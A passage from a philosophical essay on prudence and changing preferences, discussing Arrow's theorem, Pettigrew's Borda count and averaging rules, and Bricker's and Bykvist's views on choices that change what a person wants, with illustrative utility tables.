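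Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more options. Any rule that meets all of them except the ban on dictators must let one voter dictate the result. With only two options, no third option can affect the result, and majority voting meets all the conditions.

Other writers connected Arrow's theorem with individual choice long before Pettigrew. The title of Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause's *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (1986) recalls Faust's complaint that two souls live in his breast. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) questions the common assumption that individual choice is much easier to study than collective choice. Gaertner discusses the theorem's use in the philosophy of science and engineering, where the "voters" are criteria such as the accuracy and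 simplicity of a theory or the weight and cost of a car. A person's selves at different times differ from Faust's two souls and the engineer's criteria because they are not all present at once, and some of them may never exist.

### Which condition to give up

Pettigrew doubts even Weak Pareto, which looks the safest of the three, because people can agree for conflicting reasons, as in his restaurant example. In another of his cases, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B of a flooding mine, and rescuers can block only one shaft. Blocking the right one saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and blocking neither kills one miner. Kai is certain the miners are in A, and Leo is certain they are in B, so each thinks some other plan is better than blocking neither. Yet if we average their beliefs, blocking neither saves nine miners, while blocking either shaft saves an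 expected five.

This case shows that agreement can be superficial, though it is not strictly a counterexample to Weak Pareto, since there is no one plan that both men prefer to blocking neither. The worry mostly disappears within one life, because Pettigrew uses only the person's present beliefs. If all her selves would prefer A to B given what she believes now, then any weighted average of their utilities also favours A, provided that the selves and their weights stay the same in every state.

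No Dictator seems right for the reason Pettigrew gave against letting the present self overrule the others. He applies that reason to other possible dictators, such as a person's earliest self or the self at her intellectual and moral peak. Deferring to her wisest self has some appeal, and Gaertner reports that the philosopher Marcel Weber would similarly let one criterion, fruitfulness, dictate the choice between scientific theories. But her selves will probably disagree about which of them is wisest.

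We could also stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of rankings. Suppose we can place the options on a line, and each self has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters they never produce a majority cycle. Nagel's person might want a very adventurous life at twenty, a moderately adventurous one at forty-five and a quiet one at seventy. If her rankings are single-peaked, the moderate life beats each of the others by two votes to one.

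This works for a question like how much adventure to have, but many choices involve several considerations. Gaertner gives an engineering example with four designs of increasing power. Ranking them by weight, by cost and by power-to-weight ratio produces three sensible rankings that do not fit on any single line.

Pettigrew instead gives up Independence.

### The Borda count

He gives the Borda count as an example of a rule that violates Independence. With five options, each voter gives 5 points to her favourite, 4 to the next, and so on down to 1. The option with the highest average score wins.

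Pettigrew applies it to two people, whom we can call Ada and Ben, who are each choosing between five jobs. Their values will change over the next two years, and each has two possible future selves, which are equally likely:

| | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada now | Police | Librarian | Carpenter | Actor | Ranger |
| Ada, future 1 | Librarian | Police | Actor | Carpenter | Ranger |
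| Ada, future 2 | Librarian | Ranger | Police | Carpenter | Actor |
| Ben now | Police | Carpenter | Ranger | Actor | Librarian |
| Ben, future 1 | Librarian | Actor | Police | Carpenter | Ranger |
| Ben, future 2 | Actor | Carpenter | Ranger | Librarian | Police |

Only one of the two future selves will exist, so Pettigrew averages the present self's points with those of each future self, and averages the two results. For Ada, police work scores (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 in the first future and (5 + 3)/2 = 4 in the second, which gives 4.25 overall. Being a librarian scores 4.5 in both futures, so it ranks higher.

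For Ben, police work scores 4 and 3, or 3.5 overall; being a librarian scores 3 and 1.5, or 2.25 overall. Ben should therefore prefer police work to being a librarian, although carpentry also scores 3.5 and ties with police work for first place.

Ada and Ben both prefer the police to the library now, and all four future selves prefer the library. Independence therefore requires the same ranking of these two options for both people, but the Borda count puts the library first for Ada and the police first for Ben.

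Pettigrew thinks the different answers are reasonable because the other jobs roughly indicate how strong each preference is. Ben now places three jobs between the police and the library, whereas Ada places none, which suggests that his preference for the police is stronger than hers. In his second possible future, he ranks the library only one place above the police, fourth rather than fifth.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, also joins "many others" in thinking it was a mistake to impose Independence on ethical methods of combining preferences. Pearce blames the influence of logical positivism on economics. This philosophical movement dismissed claims nobody could test by observation or logic.

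Even so, Independence guards against a real problem. Suppose Ada hears about a sixth job, as a customs officer. Her present self ranks it just below the police, and both future selves rank it last. With 6 points now available for first place, the police score 5.25 and the library 5, so the police overtake the library. The customs job scores only 3. Ada feels the same as before about the police and the library, both now and later, but adding a job to the list has changed which of them she should choose.

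### Why utilities are better than rankings

The customs job can make this difference because the number of options ranked between two others is a poor measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. Pettigrew makes the same point about the present selves. Ada might love the idea of police work and care very little for the other four jobs, while Ben might love all five almost equally. The Borda count would still treat Ben's preference for the police over the library as four times as strong as Ada's, because the jobs are four places apart on his list and next to each other on hers.

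He then gives utilities for two groups of three voters. They can equally represent two women at three times of life, each deciding between options A and B:

| | First self | Second self | Third self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman, A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First woman, B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second woman, A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second woman, B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both lives, the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B. Any rule that uses only rankings must therefore give the same result for both women, and a majority vote chooses A for each. But the second woman's first and third selves prefer A only slightly, while her second self would be much worse off with A than with B. Averaging takes the strength of these preferences into account and selects B for her.

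Pettigrew concludes that we should use the strengths of preferences directly if we know them, instead of guessing at them from rankings. Averaging also avoids the problem with the customs job and keeps what seems right about Independence, because an option's average depends only on how the selves value that option.

Arrow worked with rankings because he thought we could not be sure we were measuring different people's utilities on the same scale. If that were also true of one person's selves, the averages in the table would mean nothing, and the Borda count might be the best we could do. Pettigrew allows that it may be a good method when rankings are all we have.

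### An electorate that depends on the choice

When the voters are one person's selves at different times, the result of the vote often determines who the voters are, unlike in an ordinary election, where the voters exist beforehand. For example, a later Aneri who prefers police work will exist only if Aneri joins the police.

Suppose her present self and one later self have a vote each. If she joins the police, the vote is tied, because her present self prefers conservation and her later self prefers the police. If she takes the conservation job and her values stay the same, both selves prefer conservation. She could instead give a vote to her present self and both possible later selves, which would favour conservation by two to one, but one of those later selves will never exist.

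The Borda count can at least score each job using only the selves she would have if she took it. With two options, first place is worth 2 points and second place 1. The police job then averages 1.5 points, with 1 now and 2 later, and the conservation job averages 2.

Conservation wins under this method no matter how well police work would come to suit her. If she already ranks an option first and choosing it wouldn't change her preferences, both selves rank it first, so nothing can beat it. This makes the method strongly biased against change. Averaging has no such built-in bias. With Pettigrew's numbers for Aneri and equal weights for her two selves, averaging gives police work 6.5 and conservation 5.

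### How many voters a life contains

A country can count its adult citizens, but a life does not come already divided into voters. Suppose a woman leaves a box of diaries when she dies at eighty. From the age of twenty until she was thirty-two, she wanted someone to burn them after her death. From thirty-two to sixty-eight she wanted someone to publish them, and for her last twelve years she again wanted them burnt. If each part of her adult life votes for what she wanted during most of it, the result depends on the size of the parts:

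| One vote for each | Burn | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Period with the same preference | 2 | 1 |
| Twenty-year stage | 2 | 1 |
| Decade | 2 | 4 |
| Year | 24 | 36 |

Her wishes are the same in every row. She wanted publication from forty to sixty and for eight years on either side, but the twenty-year stages hide those additional years, much as electoral district boundaries can hide a party's support.

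Giving a vote to each period in which a person's preferences stay the same fits the way philosophers use the word "self", but it makes trivial changes important. Suppose that until last month Ada ranked the ranger's job above acting at the bottom of her list, and has since swapped the two. If last month's self also gets a vote, two selves now put the police first and the library second. The police then score 4.5 and the library about 4.33, so the decision changes from the library to the police, even though Ada only changed her mind about two jobs she was never going to take. If her preferences drift continuously, as with Bostrom's Bob and his favourite colour, there is no sensible number of selves to count.

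Giving equal slices of time one vote each avoids both problems. As the slices get shorter, the vote comes closer to comparing how long she held each preference. But this brings back the difficulty about the late convert in a worse form, because her fifteen years of faith now lose to fifty of atheism no matter how strong the faith is.

We could instead give the votes different weights. Gaertner discusses something similar in engineering, where the criteria for a design are rarely equally important. He suggests that an engineer could count an important criterion more than once, or add another closely related to it. The engineer does this on purpose, after deciding that safety, say, matters more than cost. But someone who divides her youth into five selves and her old age into one may have given youth five times the weight without deciding that it matters more.

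Weighting the votes would solve the problem if dividing a self also divided its weight. If Ada's present self were split into two halves with half a vote each, every score would stay the same. But we would still need to know how much weight each part of her life deserves, which is the same question that averaging left open.

### Changing a preference instead of misreporting it

The usual complaint about the Borda count is that it rewards dishonest voting. If a voter's favourite has one serious rival, she can help her favourite by ranking the rival last. Pettigrew replies that a person's selves cannot vote dishonestly, because the rule uses their actual rankings rather than rankings they report.

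But a self might try to change its ranking. Ada's present self wants to join the police and can foresee that the library will win. If she could make herself dislike books so much that the library fell to the bottom of her present ranking, the library's score would drop to 3 and the police would win with 4.25, although both possible future selves prefer the library. Pettigrew calls this "preference-management". He says it is not obviously possible and, even if it were, would not be a strong reason to reject the Borda count.

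It may be easier than he suggests, since Ada does not need to hate books. If she took a woodwork course and came to like carpentry slightly more than library work, the library would slip to third place on her present list. Its score would then fall to 4, low enough for the police to win.

A self lasts only as long as its preferences do, so the Ada who finishes the course is strictly a new self, and the one who enrolled becomes a past self. Giving both of them a vote helps the police even more, by 4.5 to 4. Unlike an ordinary voter, a person may therefore gain a vote by changing her mind.

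### Agreement instead of a vote

A vote with sensible weights can still leave the same self on the losing side every time. *Prudence and Justice* (Bruckner 2004) proposes an alternative based on contractarianism, the view that principles of justice are those that people with competing claims would agree on in suitable circumstances. In Bruckner's version, the competing claims belong to one person at different times. Each conflicting self has a representative who argues for it, and the principles of prudence are the ones these representatives would accept.

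The main attraction is that an agreement needs every side's consent. A woman's fifty atheist years could not simply outvote her fifteen religious ones, because the representative of the religious years would reject a rule that always let the majority win. The representatives might agree that each self should have most of the say over its own period, which is close to Hare's requirement. They might also insist on protecting health, education and basic freedoms, as Viganò recommends.

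What the representatives would agree on depends heavily on how we describe their meeting. If they know which selves they speak for, the present self's representative can threaten to walk out, since the present self will act if the talks fail. The past selves' representatives have nothing to threaten with. If none of them know which self they speak for, the bargaining is more equal, but the result is still uncertain. They might choose what is best on average for the selves, since each could turn out to represent any of them, or they might protect the worst-off self, much as John Rawls's theory of justice protects the worst-off members of society.

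We also have to decide who gets a representative. If we include selves that would exist only under some options, most representatives will speak for selves that never exist. If we leave them out, Aneri's future police self has no representative when she decides whether to join. Bruckner's approach treats minorities better than a vote does, but, like a vote, it requires us to decide who the parties are and how many there should be.

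### Whether selves can treat each other unfairly

The contract also assumes that selves have claims against one another, as citizens do. The obvious objection is that the same person bears the loss and receives the gain. Taking money from one citizen to benefit another may be unfair even if it increases total welfare, but a person who goes to the dentist today to avoid toothache next month is making a sensible decision.

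*Prudence and Perdurance* discusses a version of the problem that arises for philosophers who think people are made up of temporal parts, much as a road is made up of stretches. Suppose someone spends three months learning to swim so that she can enjoy a month on a coral reef. The three-month part of her that does the work ends before the holiday begins. Some critics conclude that this part has been exploited, and that we should therefore reject the view that people have temporal parts.

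*Prudence and Perdurance* replies that the short-lived stages of a person are the ones who deliberate and act. The stage that chooses to learn to swim does so for its own reasons, so it is not the victim of somebody else's plan. The paper also argues that every stage has some reason to promote the wellbeing of later ones, and that ordinary reasons based on its own desires are enough to explain this. The hardest case for this claim is someone like Jeremy, who at thirteen does not care at all what happens to him at eighty-nine.

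Even if that argument gives us a reason to promote a later self's wellbeing, it doesn't show that we have a duty to treat that self fairly. We can test whether we do by adding numbers to the swimming example. Without the lessons, each of the four months rates 5. With them, the first three rate 3 and the last rates 15. A rule that protected the worst-off month would forbid the lessons, which seems absurd, because she wants the holiday while she is practising and she is the one who will have it. As the philosopher Marya Schechtman says about a pay cheque, "I am only compensated if I get the money".

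The case is less clear when her values change. Suppose a woman of twenty who hates quiet puts all her savings into a country cottage because she knows she will love it at seventy. The same person pays and benefits, as with the swimming lessons, but the young woman gives up things she cares about for something she considers worthless. It is not much comfort to her that she will get the benefit herself. If selves ever have a complaint of unfairness, it is probably when they disagree about what is worth having, not whenever one period is harder than another.

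One could reply that her only complaint is that she prefers to spend the money now, and any rule that counts her preferences already includes that one. To see whether fairness adds anything, we can compare two plans with the same average. One gives her young and old selves 6 each, and the other gives them 10 and 2. If her values never changed, there would be little reason to insist on the even plan. But if the two selves have opposed ideas of a good life, and she cannot show that either is mistaken, the even plan seems a reasonable compromise. Fairness therefore has some role within a life, though a weaker one than it has between people.

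There is also a political reason to keep the role weak. *Prudence and Perdurance* notes that some writers have used the distinctness of future selves to justify interfering with people who harm themselves. If a smoker's older self has the same claims against her as a stranger would, smoking counts as harming someone else, and the state may stop her for that reason. If fairness between her selves is only something she weighs when she decides, nobody else gains a right to enforce it.

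## Conditional preferences and choices that change what a person wants

Before weighing a person's earlier preferences against her later ones, we should check that they really conflict. They do not if she wanted something only on condition that she would still want it later, as with the dessert in Bricker's example. The problem is harder when the choice itself determines what she will want later.

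### Wishes that depend on their own survival

Bykvist guesses that many people want to be married only if they would still favour being married once they were.

Bricker makes the idea precise by treating preferences as comparisons between whole possible worlds, which include what the person will want as well as what she will get. The question "Do you want to be married in ten years?" then covers two comparisons, one between worlds in which she still favours marriage and one between worlds in which she doesn't. Here are some invented ratings by two women who both hope to marry:

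| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Married, and still favours marriage | 8 | 8 |
| Single, but still favours marriage | 2 | 2 |
| Married, but no longer favours marriage | 1 | 6 |
| Single, and no longer favours marriage | 5 | 3 |

The first woman's wish is conditional. If she is going to lose interest in marriage, she would rather be single (5 against 1). The second woman's wish is unconditional because it expresses an ideal. She would rather be married whether or not she loses interest in marriage, perhaps because her religion teaches that marriage is sacred.

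A case from Bricker suggests how to tell the two apart. A man spends his life trying to write a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it, falls fatally ill and must either send the manuscript to a publisher or leave it where nobody will find it. At the last moment he calmly decides that he cares nothing about posthumous fame and would rather not publish. If asked in his youth whether to leave this decision to his altered later self, he would probably have said "definitely not!" By contrast, a diner who learns that she will be too full for dessert would happily leave the decision about dessert to her later self.

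So the conflict over dessert disappears, but the conflict over the manuscript remains. Bricker thinks a prudent author would take his earlier wishes into account. He also describes a "future-directed" kind of prudence that ignores past preferences, under which the author clearly should not publish.

A conditional wish can end in two ways. The diner may no longer mind whether dessert arrives, or she may side with her later self and prefer to go without, which is how Bricker describes the case. The difference matters for any rule that counts or averages preferences, because only the later self opposes dessert in the first case, while both selves oppose it in the second.

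### Tastes that vary with circumstances

Some preferences depend on circumstances, including what a person has recently had. Someone may want oranges on most days but an apple after a week of oranges. Her preference would appear to reverse repeatedly in a record of her choices, but she need not have changed her mind, because an apple after a week of oranges is a different option from an apple after a week of apples.

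She can still make mistakes about such tastes. She might want an apple today, expect to want another tomorrow, and buy two, then find in the morning that she would rather have an orange. Asking her today what she will want tomorrow would then give the wrong answer. We would learn more by watching her choices over several weeks, or by asking whether she wants to follow her tastes as they vary, since her answer to that can stay the same even as her taste in fruit changes.

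Pettigrew treats Erik's loss of interest in theme parks this way, but in *Existing Solutions I*, a chapter of the published version of his book, he says that not all changes of preference are of this kind. Nagel's person does not seem to have tired of adventure as one tires of oranges. If she had, a few quiet years would bring the appetite back.

### When the condition itself changes

Whether a wish is conditional can also change. Suppose that at thirty, a woman wants her marriage to last only as long as she still wants it. At forty she becomes religious, and wants to stay married even if she later regrets it. At fifty she has lost her faith and wants to leave.

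Her wish at thirty does not count against her leaving, and it counts in favor of leaving if it was a wish to follow her later preferences. But her wish at forty was about exactly this situation, and it conflicts with what she wants at fifty. Her more relaxed attitude at thirty does not remove that conflict, because by forty she had rejected that attitude.

We could ask whether her wish at forty was conditional on something else, such as her continuing to believe that vows are binding. If it was, the conflict disappears, but it remains if she wanted to keep her vow even if she stopped believing in vows. We can repeat the question for each new condition, but once we reach a wish she holds unconditionally, we need some other rule to weigh it against what she wants now.

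A condition can also be too easy to meet. Suppose the woman's husband secretly gave her a drug that kept her fond of him. She would still favour the marriage, as she wanted at thirty, but she would surely object to the method. A more careful wish would cover how she comes to have her later preferences as well as what they are.

### Choices that create the preferences used to judge them

Bykvist imagines a philosopher choosing between a teaching job in Oxford and life in Sweden as a professional folk fiddler. He will come to prefer whichever he chooses. The person considering marriage has the opposite problem, because she will prefer whichever life she does not choose. Marrying would give her perfectionist ideas about marriage that her own marriage would not live up to.

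In Bykvist's matrix for such choices, the rows and columns stand for possible lives instead of periods. He does not say which numbers belong to which job, so the labels here are only one way of reading his example:

| | About Oxford | About Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| As a philosopher in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| As a fiddler in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

With similar labels, his numbers for the marriage are:

| | About being married | About being single |
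|---|---|---|
| If married | −2 | 0 |
| If single | 8 | 6 |

Conditional preferences help with the choice about marriage. If the single person wants to be married only if she would favour it once married, she will drop the wish when she learns that she wouldn't. She can then stay single without regret. Conditional preferences are less useful for the choice of career. If the philosopher would favour either life while leading it, a wish for either life meets the condition, so he still has to choose between them.

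He might go by the preferences he will in fact end up with. But then Oxford is the better choice if he goes to Oxford, and Sweden is if he goes to Sweden. Bykvist objects that he would need to know what he is going to do before he could work out what he should do, and by then he would have nothing left to deliberate about. The person considering marriage would fare even worse, because whatever she did would turn out to be wrong.

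Bricker further objects to this approach with the example of a pill that makes a man the willing slave of a cruel master. He will be miserable, and his life will have negative utility by his own standards, but the pill also makes him prefer whatever actually happens to anything else that might have happened. If we judge his choice only by his resulting preferences between lives, taking the pill was ideal, since he ranks every other life below his own. This can't be right if without the pill he would have had a life he was glad of.

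In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist proposes counting only how a person feels about a life when she is actually leading it, and ignoring how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. This applies the idea behind diagonalism to different possible lives instead of different periods of one life.

In the career case we therefore compare 0 with 8, and the philosopher should become a fiddler. In the marriage case we compare −2 with 6, and the person should stay single. She will then wish she were married but like her life, whereas she would dislike her life if she married.

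The alternative is to have each possible self rate the other lives too, and to add up the ratings each life receives. In both of these cases that gives a tie at 6 each. Bykvist shows that this method can also make the ranking of two lives depend on an irrelevant third. Suppose a person would rate her first life at 0, meaning she is neutral about it, and her second at 20, whichever of the two she led. The totals are 0 and 40, so the second life is better. If a third life is added in which she would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5, the totals become 50 and 45. The first life now ranks higher, although she would still be neutral about it while leading it and would still love the second.

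Bricker also rejects this approach. He points out that for every mistake he might have made, there is a possible version of him who made it, and he sees no reason to care what those versions would think of his life.

### Bykvist's inconsistency proof

In the marriage case each self prefers the life she does not have. Suppose instead that both would prefer to be married:

| | About being married | About being single |
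|---|---|---|
| If married | 0 | −2 |
| If single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist uses these numbers to show that two attractive principles contradict each other:

- **World-Bound Well-Being:** a life is good for a person if and only if she favours it when she is leading it.
- **Dominance:** if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first life is better for her than the second.

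World-Bound Well-Being connects what is good for her with what she favours. Dominance connects what is better for her with what she prefers, and applies only when her preference is the same in both lives. The proof goes as follows:

1. By World-Bound Well-Being, being married is not good for her, because she would be neutral about it.
2. By World-Bound Well-Being, being single is good for her, because she would favour it.
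3. A life that isn't good for her cannot leave her better off than one that is, so she is not better off married.
4. Being married is therefore not better for her than being single.
5. By Dominance, being married is better for her than being single, because she would prefer it in either life (0 against −2, and 8 against 6).

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The proof uses only the order of the two numbers in each row and whether each number on the diagonal is positive. It does not compare the strength of one possible self's attitudes with that of another's, so it is hard to reject the proof by doubting that such comparisons are possible. The move in step 4 from "not better off" to "not better for her" could be questioned if she never existed in one of the options, but she exists in both.

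Bykvist gives up Dominance. His rule gives the single life a score of 6 and the married life a score of 0, so it implies that she should stay single, even though she would prefer marriage whichever life she chose.

Economists might prefer to give up World-Bound Well-Being and say that only comparisons between lives matter. Bykvist replies that someone might be indifferent between two lives whichever she led, yet hate one while leading it and love the other while leading it, just as a person can with two periods of one life. If only comparisons mattered, the two lives would be equally good for her.

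Dominance also causes trouble without any help from World-Bound Well-Being. Suppose someone can be a teacher, a sailor or a baker, and would rank the three lives as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a teacher | Baker | Teacher | Sailor |
| As a sailor | Teacher | Sailor | Baker |
| As a baker | Sailor | Baker | Teacher |

The teacher and the sailor both prefer teaching to sailing, so by Dominance teaching is better. The sailor and the baker both prefer sailing to baking, and the baker and the teacher both prefer baking to teaching. Dominance therefore ranks the three lives in a cycle and leaves her with no best choice, even though the teacher, the sailor and the baker each have coherent preferences.

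### Regret and McKerlie's comments

Giving up Dominance is harder to accept when a person would like either life equally well while leading it. In another of Bykvist's examples, a person who leads the first life would rate it at 5 and the second at 2. If she leads the second, she would rate the first at 10 and the second at 5. Bykvist's rule treats the two lives as equally good because she would rate either one at 5 while leading it. But she would prefer the first life whichever one she led, and she might well regret choosing the second.

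McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, accepts the general solution that a person should create the future self who will have higher wellbeing, but he questions how Bykvist measures wellbeing. In one of Bykvist's cases, someone would hate being married and love being single, but would prefer marriage in either life. Bykvist thinks it obvious that this person should stay single. McKerlie suggests that this judgment may reflect a belief that comparative preferences have no weight against how much a person wants her actual life.

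McKerlie describes someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets that he never managed to write a book that did justice to his best ideas. This regret seems to make his life worse. We could account for it by taking how much a person likes her life and subtracting the gap between that life and the one she ranks highest. In the example with the tied lives, the first would stay at 5 and the second would fall to 0.

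The subtraction can go badly wrong. Suppose a person would be neutral about one life and rate another at 20, whichever of them she led. After the subtraction, the first life scores −20, because she would rather have the second, and the second still scores 20. Now suppose that in the second life she also imagines a third life and rates it at 100, while in the first she is neutral about it. The second life's score drops to −60. It now counts as bad for her, and worse than the first life, only because she can imagine a life she would much prefer, even if she could never have it.

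Bykvist's main reply is that the subtraction is unnecessary. His numbers measure attitudes to whole lives, and a person's attitude to her whole life should already take account of how it feels to have that career and that regret. If she feels no regret, Bykvist doesn't think her life is worse merely because she lacks a better one. He makes the same point against the idea that every frustrated liking makes a life worse. On that view, even someone who has the life she most wants would be badly off in some respects, because she would also have liked several other lives.

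This answers the case of the unwritten book. Someone could still use comparative preferences only to break ties, so that the first life wins when both score 5. That would not contradict World-Bound Well-Being. But if the teacher, the sailor and the baker would each rate their own life at 5, all three lives tie, and breaking the ties by Dominance brings the circle back. The tie-breaker is sure to avoid the circle only when the person has two options.

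### Bricker's account of prudence

In 1980, Bricker reached a conclusion similar to Bykvist's, but he does not assume that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. He measures how she rates a life over its whole course by averaging the utilities she gives it at different times in that life. He calls the life with the highest average the most prudent.

He averages the ratings instead of adding them up because of a case about illness. A successful man learns that he has incurable cancer and can either end his life now or suffer a final year of decline. He has always thought, and always will think, that such a year would be worthless. Suppose the man rates a life of fifty-one years that includes it at 100, and a life of fifty years without it at 101. Adding up one rating for each year gives 5,100 for the longer life and 5,050 for the shorter one. The total favours the longer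 life only because it contains one more year of ratings, even though the man prefers the shorter life at every moment. The averages are 100 for the longer life and 101 for the shorter one, so averaging favours the life he prefers.

To illustrate the comparison between lives, Bricker describes a would-be philosopher who can either take his only academic job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, or drive a taxi in New York. He now thinks country life would be awful, and he would still think so in New York. If he moved to Wyoming, however, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be much more satisfied than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker concludes that he should take the job.

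The timing of the move matters because the average covers his whole life. Suppose he will live to seventy, rates the Wyoming life at −5 until he moves and 10 afterwards, and would rate the taxi driver's life at 2 throughout. If he moves at thirty, the Wyoming life averages about 3.6, so he should go. If he moves at fifty, it averages about −0.7, so he should stay. Bykvist's advice to consider how he will feel about the life while leading it does not settle the second case, because he will have spent fifty years dreading Wyoming and only twenty enjoying it.

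Bricker therefore counts the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves in evaluating the life they share, but not the preferences the person would have had in a different possible life. His reason is that prudence treats personal identity over time as fundamental, but not identity between possible lives. That seems reasonable, since the philosopher who moves to Wyoming did spend his youth disliking the country, whereas the taxi driver he might have become never exists.

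### Cheragh's novel

Pettigrew gives a literary version of the marriage problem. Cheragh has had a great novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and the finished book will fall short of them, so she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

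Knowing that she will regret either choice does not tell her what to do. By Bykvist's rule she needs to know how much she would like each life while leading it. Some invented ratings help:

| | If she writes it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cheragh now | 9 | 4 |
| Later Cheragh, having written it | 3 | 5 |
| Later Cheragh, not having written it | 9 | 4 |

If we look only at how the later selves rate their own lives, she should not write the book, because 3 is less than 4. But she also has a view now, before she chooses. Bykvist's matrices cannot represent this view, because in them her attitudes stay the same throughout each life.

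Pettigrew's averaging rule can include her present view. If her present self and whichever later self she becomes count equally, writing the novel scores 6 and not writing it scores 4. She should write it as long as her present self gets more than one sixth of the weight.

The answer also depends on whether she would be disappointed with her whole life or only with the novel. She may wish she had never bothered with this novel and still be glad to have become a better judge of literature. Her attitude to her whole life might then be 6 instead of 3, in which case she should write the book even if only the later selves count.

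### Changing one's wants instead of satisfying them

If a rule counts only how satisfied a person will be, it makes no difference whether she becomes satisfied through a change in her circumstances or a change in her preferences. Critics see this as an objection to such rules, but Bricker embraces the conclusion. He treats "Make your preferences conform to the world!" as a principle of prudence, alongside the principle that we should make the world fit our preferences.

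This is often good advice. Someone who has to live in the country may as well learn to enjoy it. But Bricker sees that the advice could be taken too far. He imagines a complacency pill that makes whoever takes it completely satisfied, whatever happens afterward. Even if a man finds the idea abhorrent now, his preferences after taking the pill may be much better satisfied than if he hadn't. The reasoning that led the philosopher to Wyoming seems to imply that he should take it.

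Bricker answers that the man might not survive taking the pill. He doubts that the complacent person would be the same man, and compares a sharp enough break in someone's preferences to death. If taking the pill is a kind of suicide, it is prudent only when every possible future is worse than not existing.

This reply would be less convincing if the pill came in a hundred small doses, each making the man slightly easier to please. No single dose would kill him, but after all hundred he would be just as complacent. Bricker suspects that personal identity comes in degrees and says that a full theory would have to account for this. The satisfaction of the man at the end could then count for less. But unless it counted for nothing, a pill that produced enough satisfaction would still be worth taking.

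Bykvist thinks that getting what a person wants is good for her only if she positively favours it, and not if she merely prefers it to its absence. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they dislike having a headache and are neutral about not having one. If a mere preference were enough, a person could make her life better by acquiring a wish not to have a headache and then not having one. Bykvist's view rules out improving a life by acquiring wishes that are easy to satisfy but whose satisfaction she is neutral about. It doesn't rule out improving a life with the complacency pill, which makes its user truly pleased with everything.

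We could count only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, as many philosophers do, and Bykvist assumes that the attitudes in his matrices meet such tests. Satisfaction from a pill might fail them. But a worker who has gradually learned to want no more than her employer offers could pass any test that the Wyoming philosopher passes. We could instead say that a life is good for someone only if she favours it and it is worthwhile. This would explain what is wrong with complacency, but we may still need preferences to choose between equally worthwhile lives, so the problem about marriage would remain.

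A better response may be to give some weight to what the person wants before she chooses. If she gets what she already wants and goes on wanting it, she satisfies both her present and her later self, whereas changing her wants to fit her circumstances satisfies only the later one. Suppose the man rates life with the pill at −10 now and would rate it at 10 after taking it, while he rates life without it at 3 throughout. On a weighted average, he should refuse the pill if his present self gets more than 35 per cent of the weight. He could still be right to change his preferences if he does not much mind the change, or if his life would otherwise be bleak.

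Counting present preferences also helps with another of Pettigrew's cases. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child who is not at risk. She now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange them for any other.

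If she would be equally happy with her life either way, a rule based only on how she will feel later gives her no reason to wait, though her present preference does. The illness itself is presumably a more important reason, but this raises the non-identity problem, because waiting would not have made that child better off; that child would never have existed. According to *The Varieties of Prudence* (2024), some personal choices are so momentous that they seem to raise a similar problem for prudence. If a choice largely determines who a person will become, her later self may be glad of it whichever way she chooses, so her gladness is weak evidence that she chose well.

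## Whether strength of preference can be compared across times

When Pettigrew averages Aneri's utilities, he assumes that a 5 from her present self means the same as a 5 from the police officer she may become. The standard way of measuring utilities, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does not guarantee this.

In this method, we assign a utility of, say, 0 to the outcome a person likes least and 10 to the one she likes most. For any other outcome, we look for a gamble between the worst and the best that she considers exactly as good. If a week by the sea is as good to her as a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 4. But the choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary. We could multiply all her utilities by any positive number, or add the same amount to each, and they would describe her choices equally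 well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

### How rescaling one self changes the answer

Suppose a woman inherits some money and can buy either a boat or a house with a garden. Whichever she buys, she will care less about sailing when she is older and more about gardening. We measure each self separately, giving 0 to having neither:

| | Neither | Boat | House | Both |
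|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Later self | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the earlier self assigns the boat a utility of 6 and the house 3, while the later self assigns the boat 2 and the house 4. The boat then totals 8 and the house 7. If we double the later self's utilities, she would still make all the same choices, even between gambles, but the boat now totals 10 and the house 11. The house has the higher total whenever we multiply her utilities by more than 1.5.

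Doubling the later self's utilities affects the ranking of options in the same way as doubling her weight. So until we have a common scale for the selves' utilities, it means little to say that two selves should count equally, or that the present self should get 60 per cent of the weight.

Pettigrew thinks that utilities measure something real. He says that a stronger desire typically produces more hope, more disappointment and a willingness to take bigger risks, and he quotes Harsanyi's remark that someone who risked his life to escape a despotic government and get a university education must have valued it very highly. Pettigrew thinks such gambles measure strength of desire as a thermometer measures temperature, and that they can sometimes mislead. We still have to line up the two selves' scales, but two matching points would be enough, because a scale has only a zero and a unit to fix.

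### Imagining being each self

Harsanyi's own method uses what he called empathetic preferences. The woman compares combinations of a self and an outcome, such as being her present self with a boat and being her later self with a garden. She then uses gambles to put them all on one scale.

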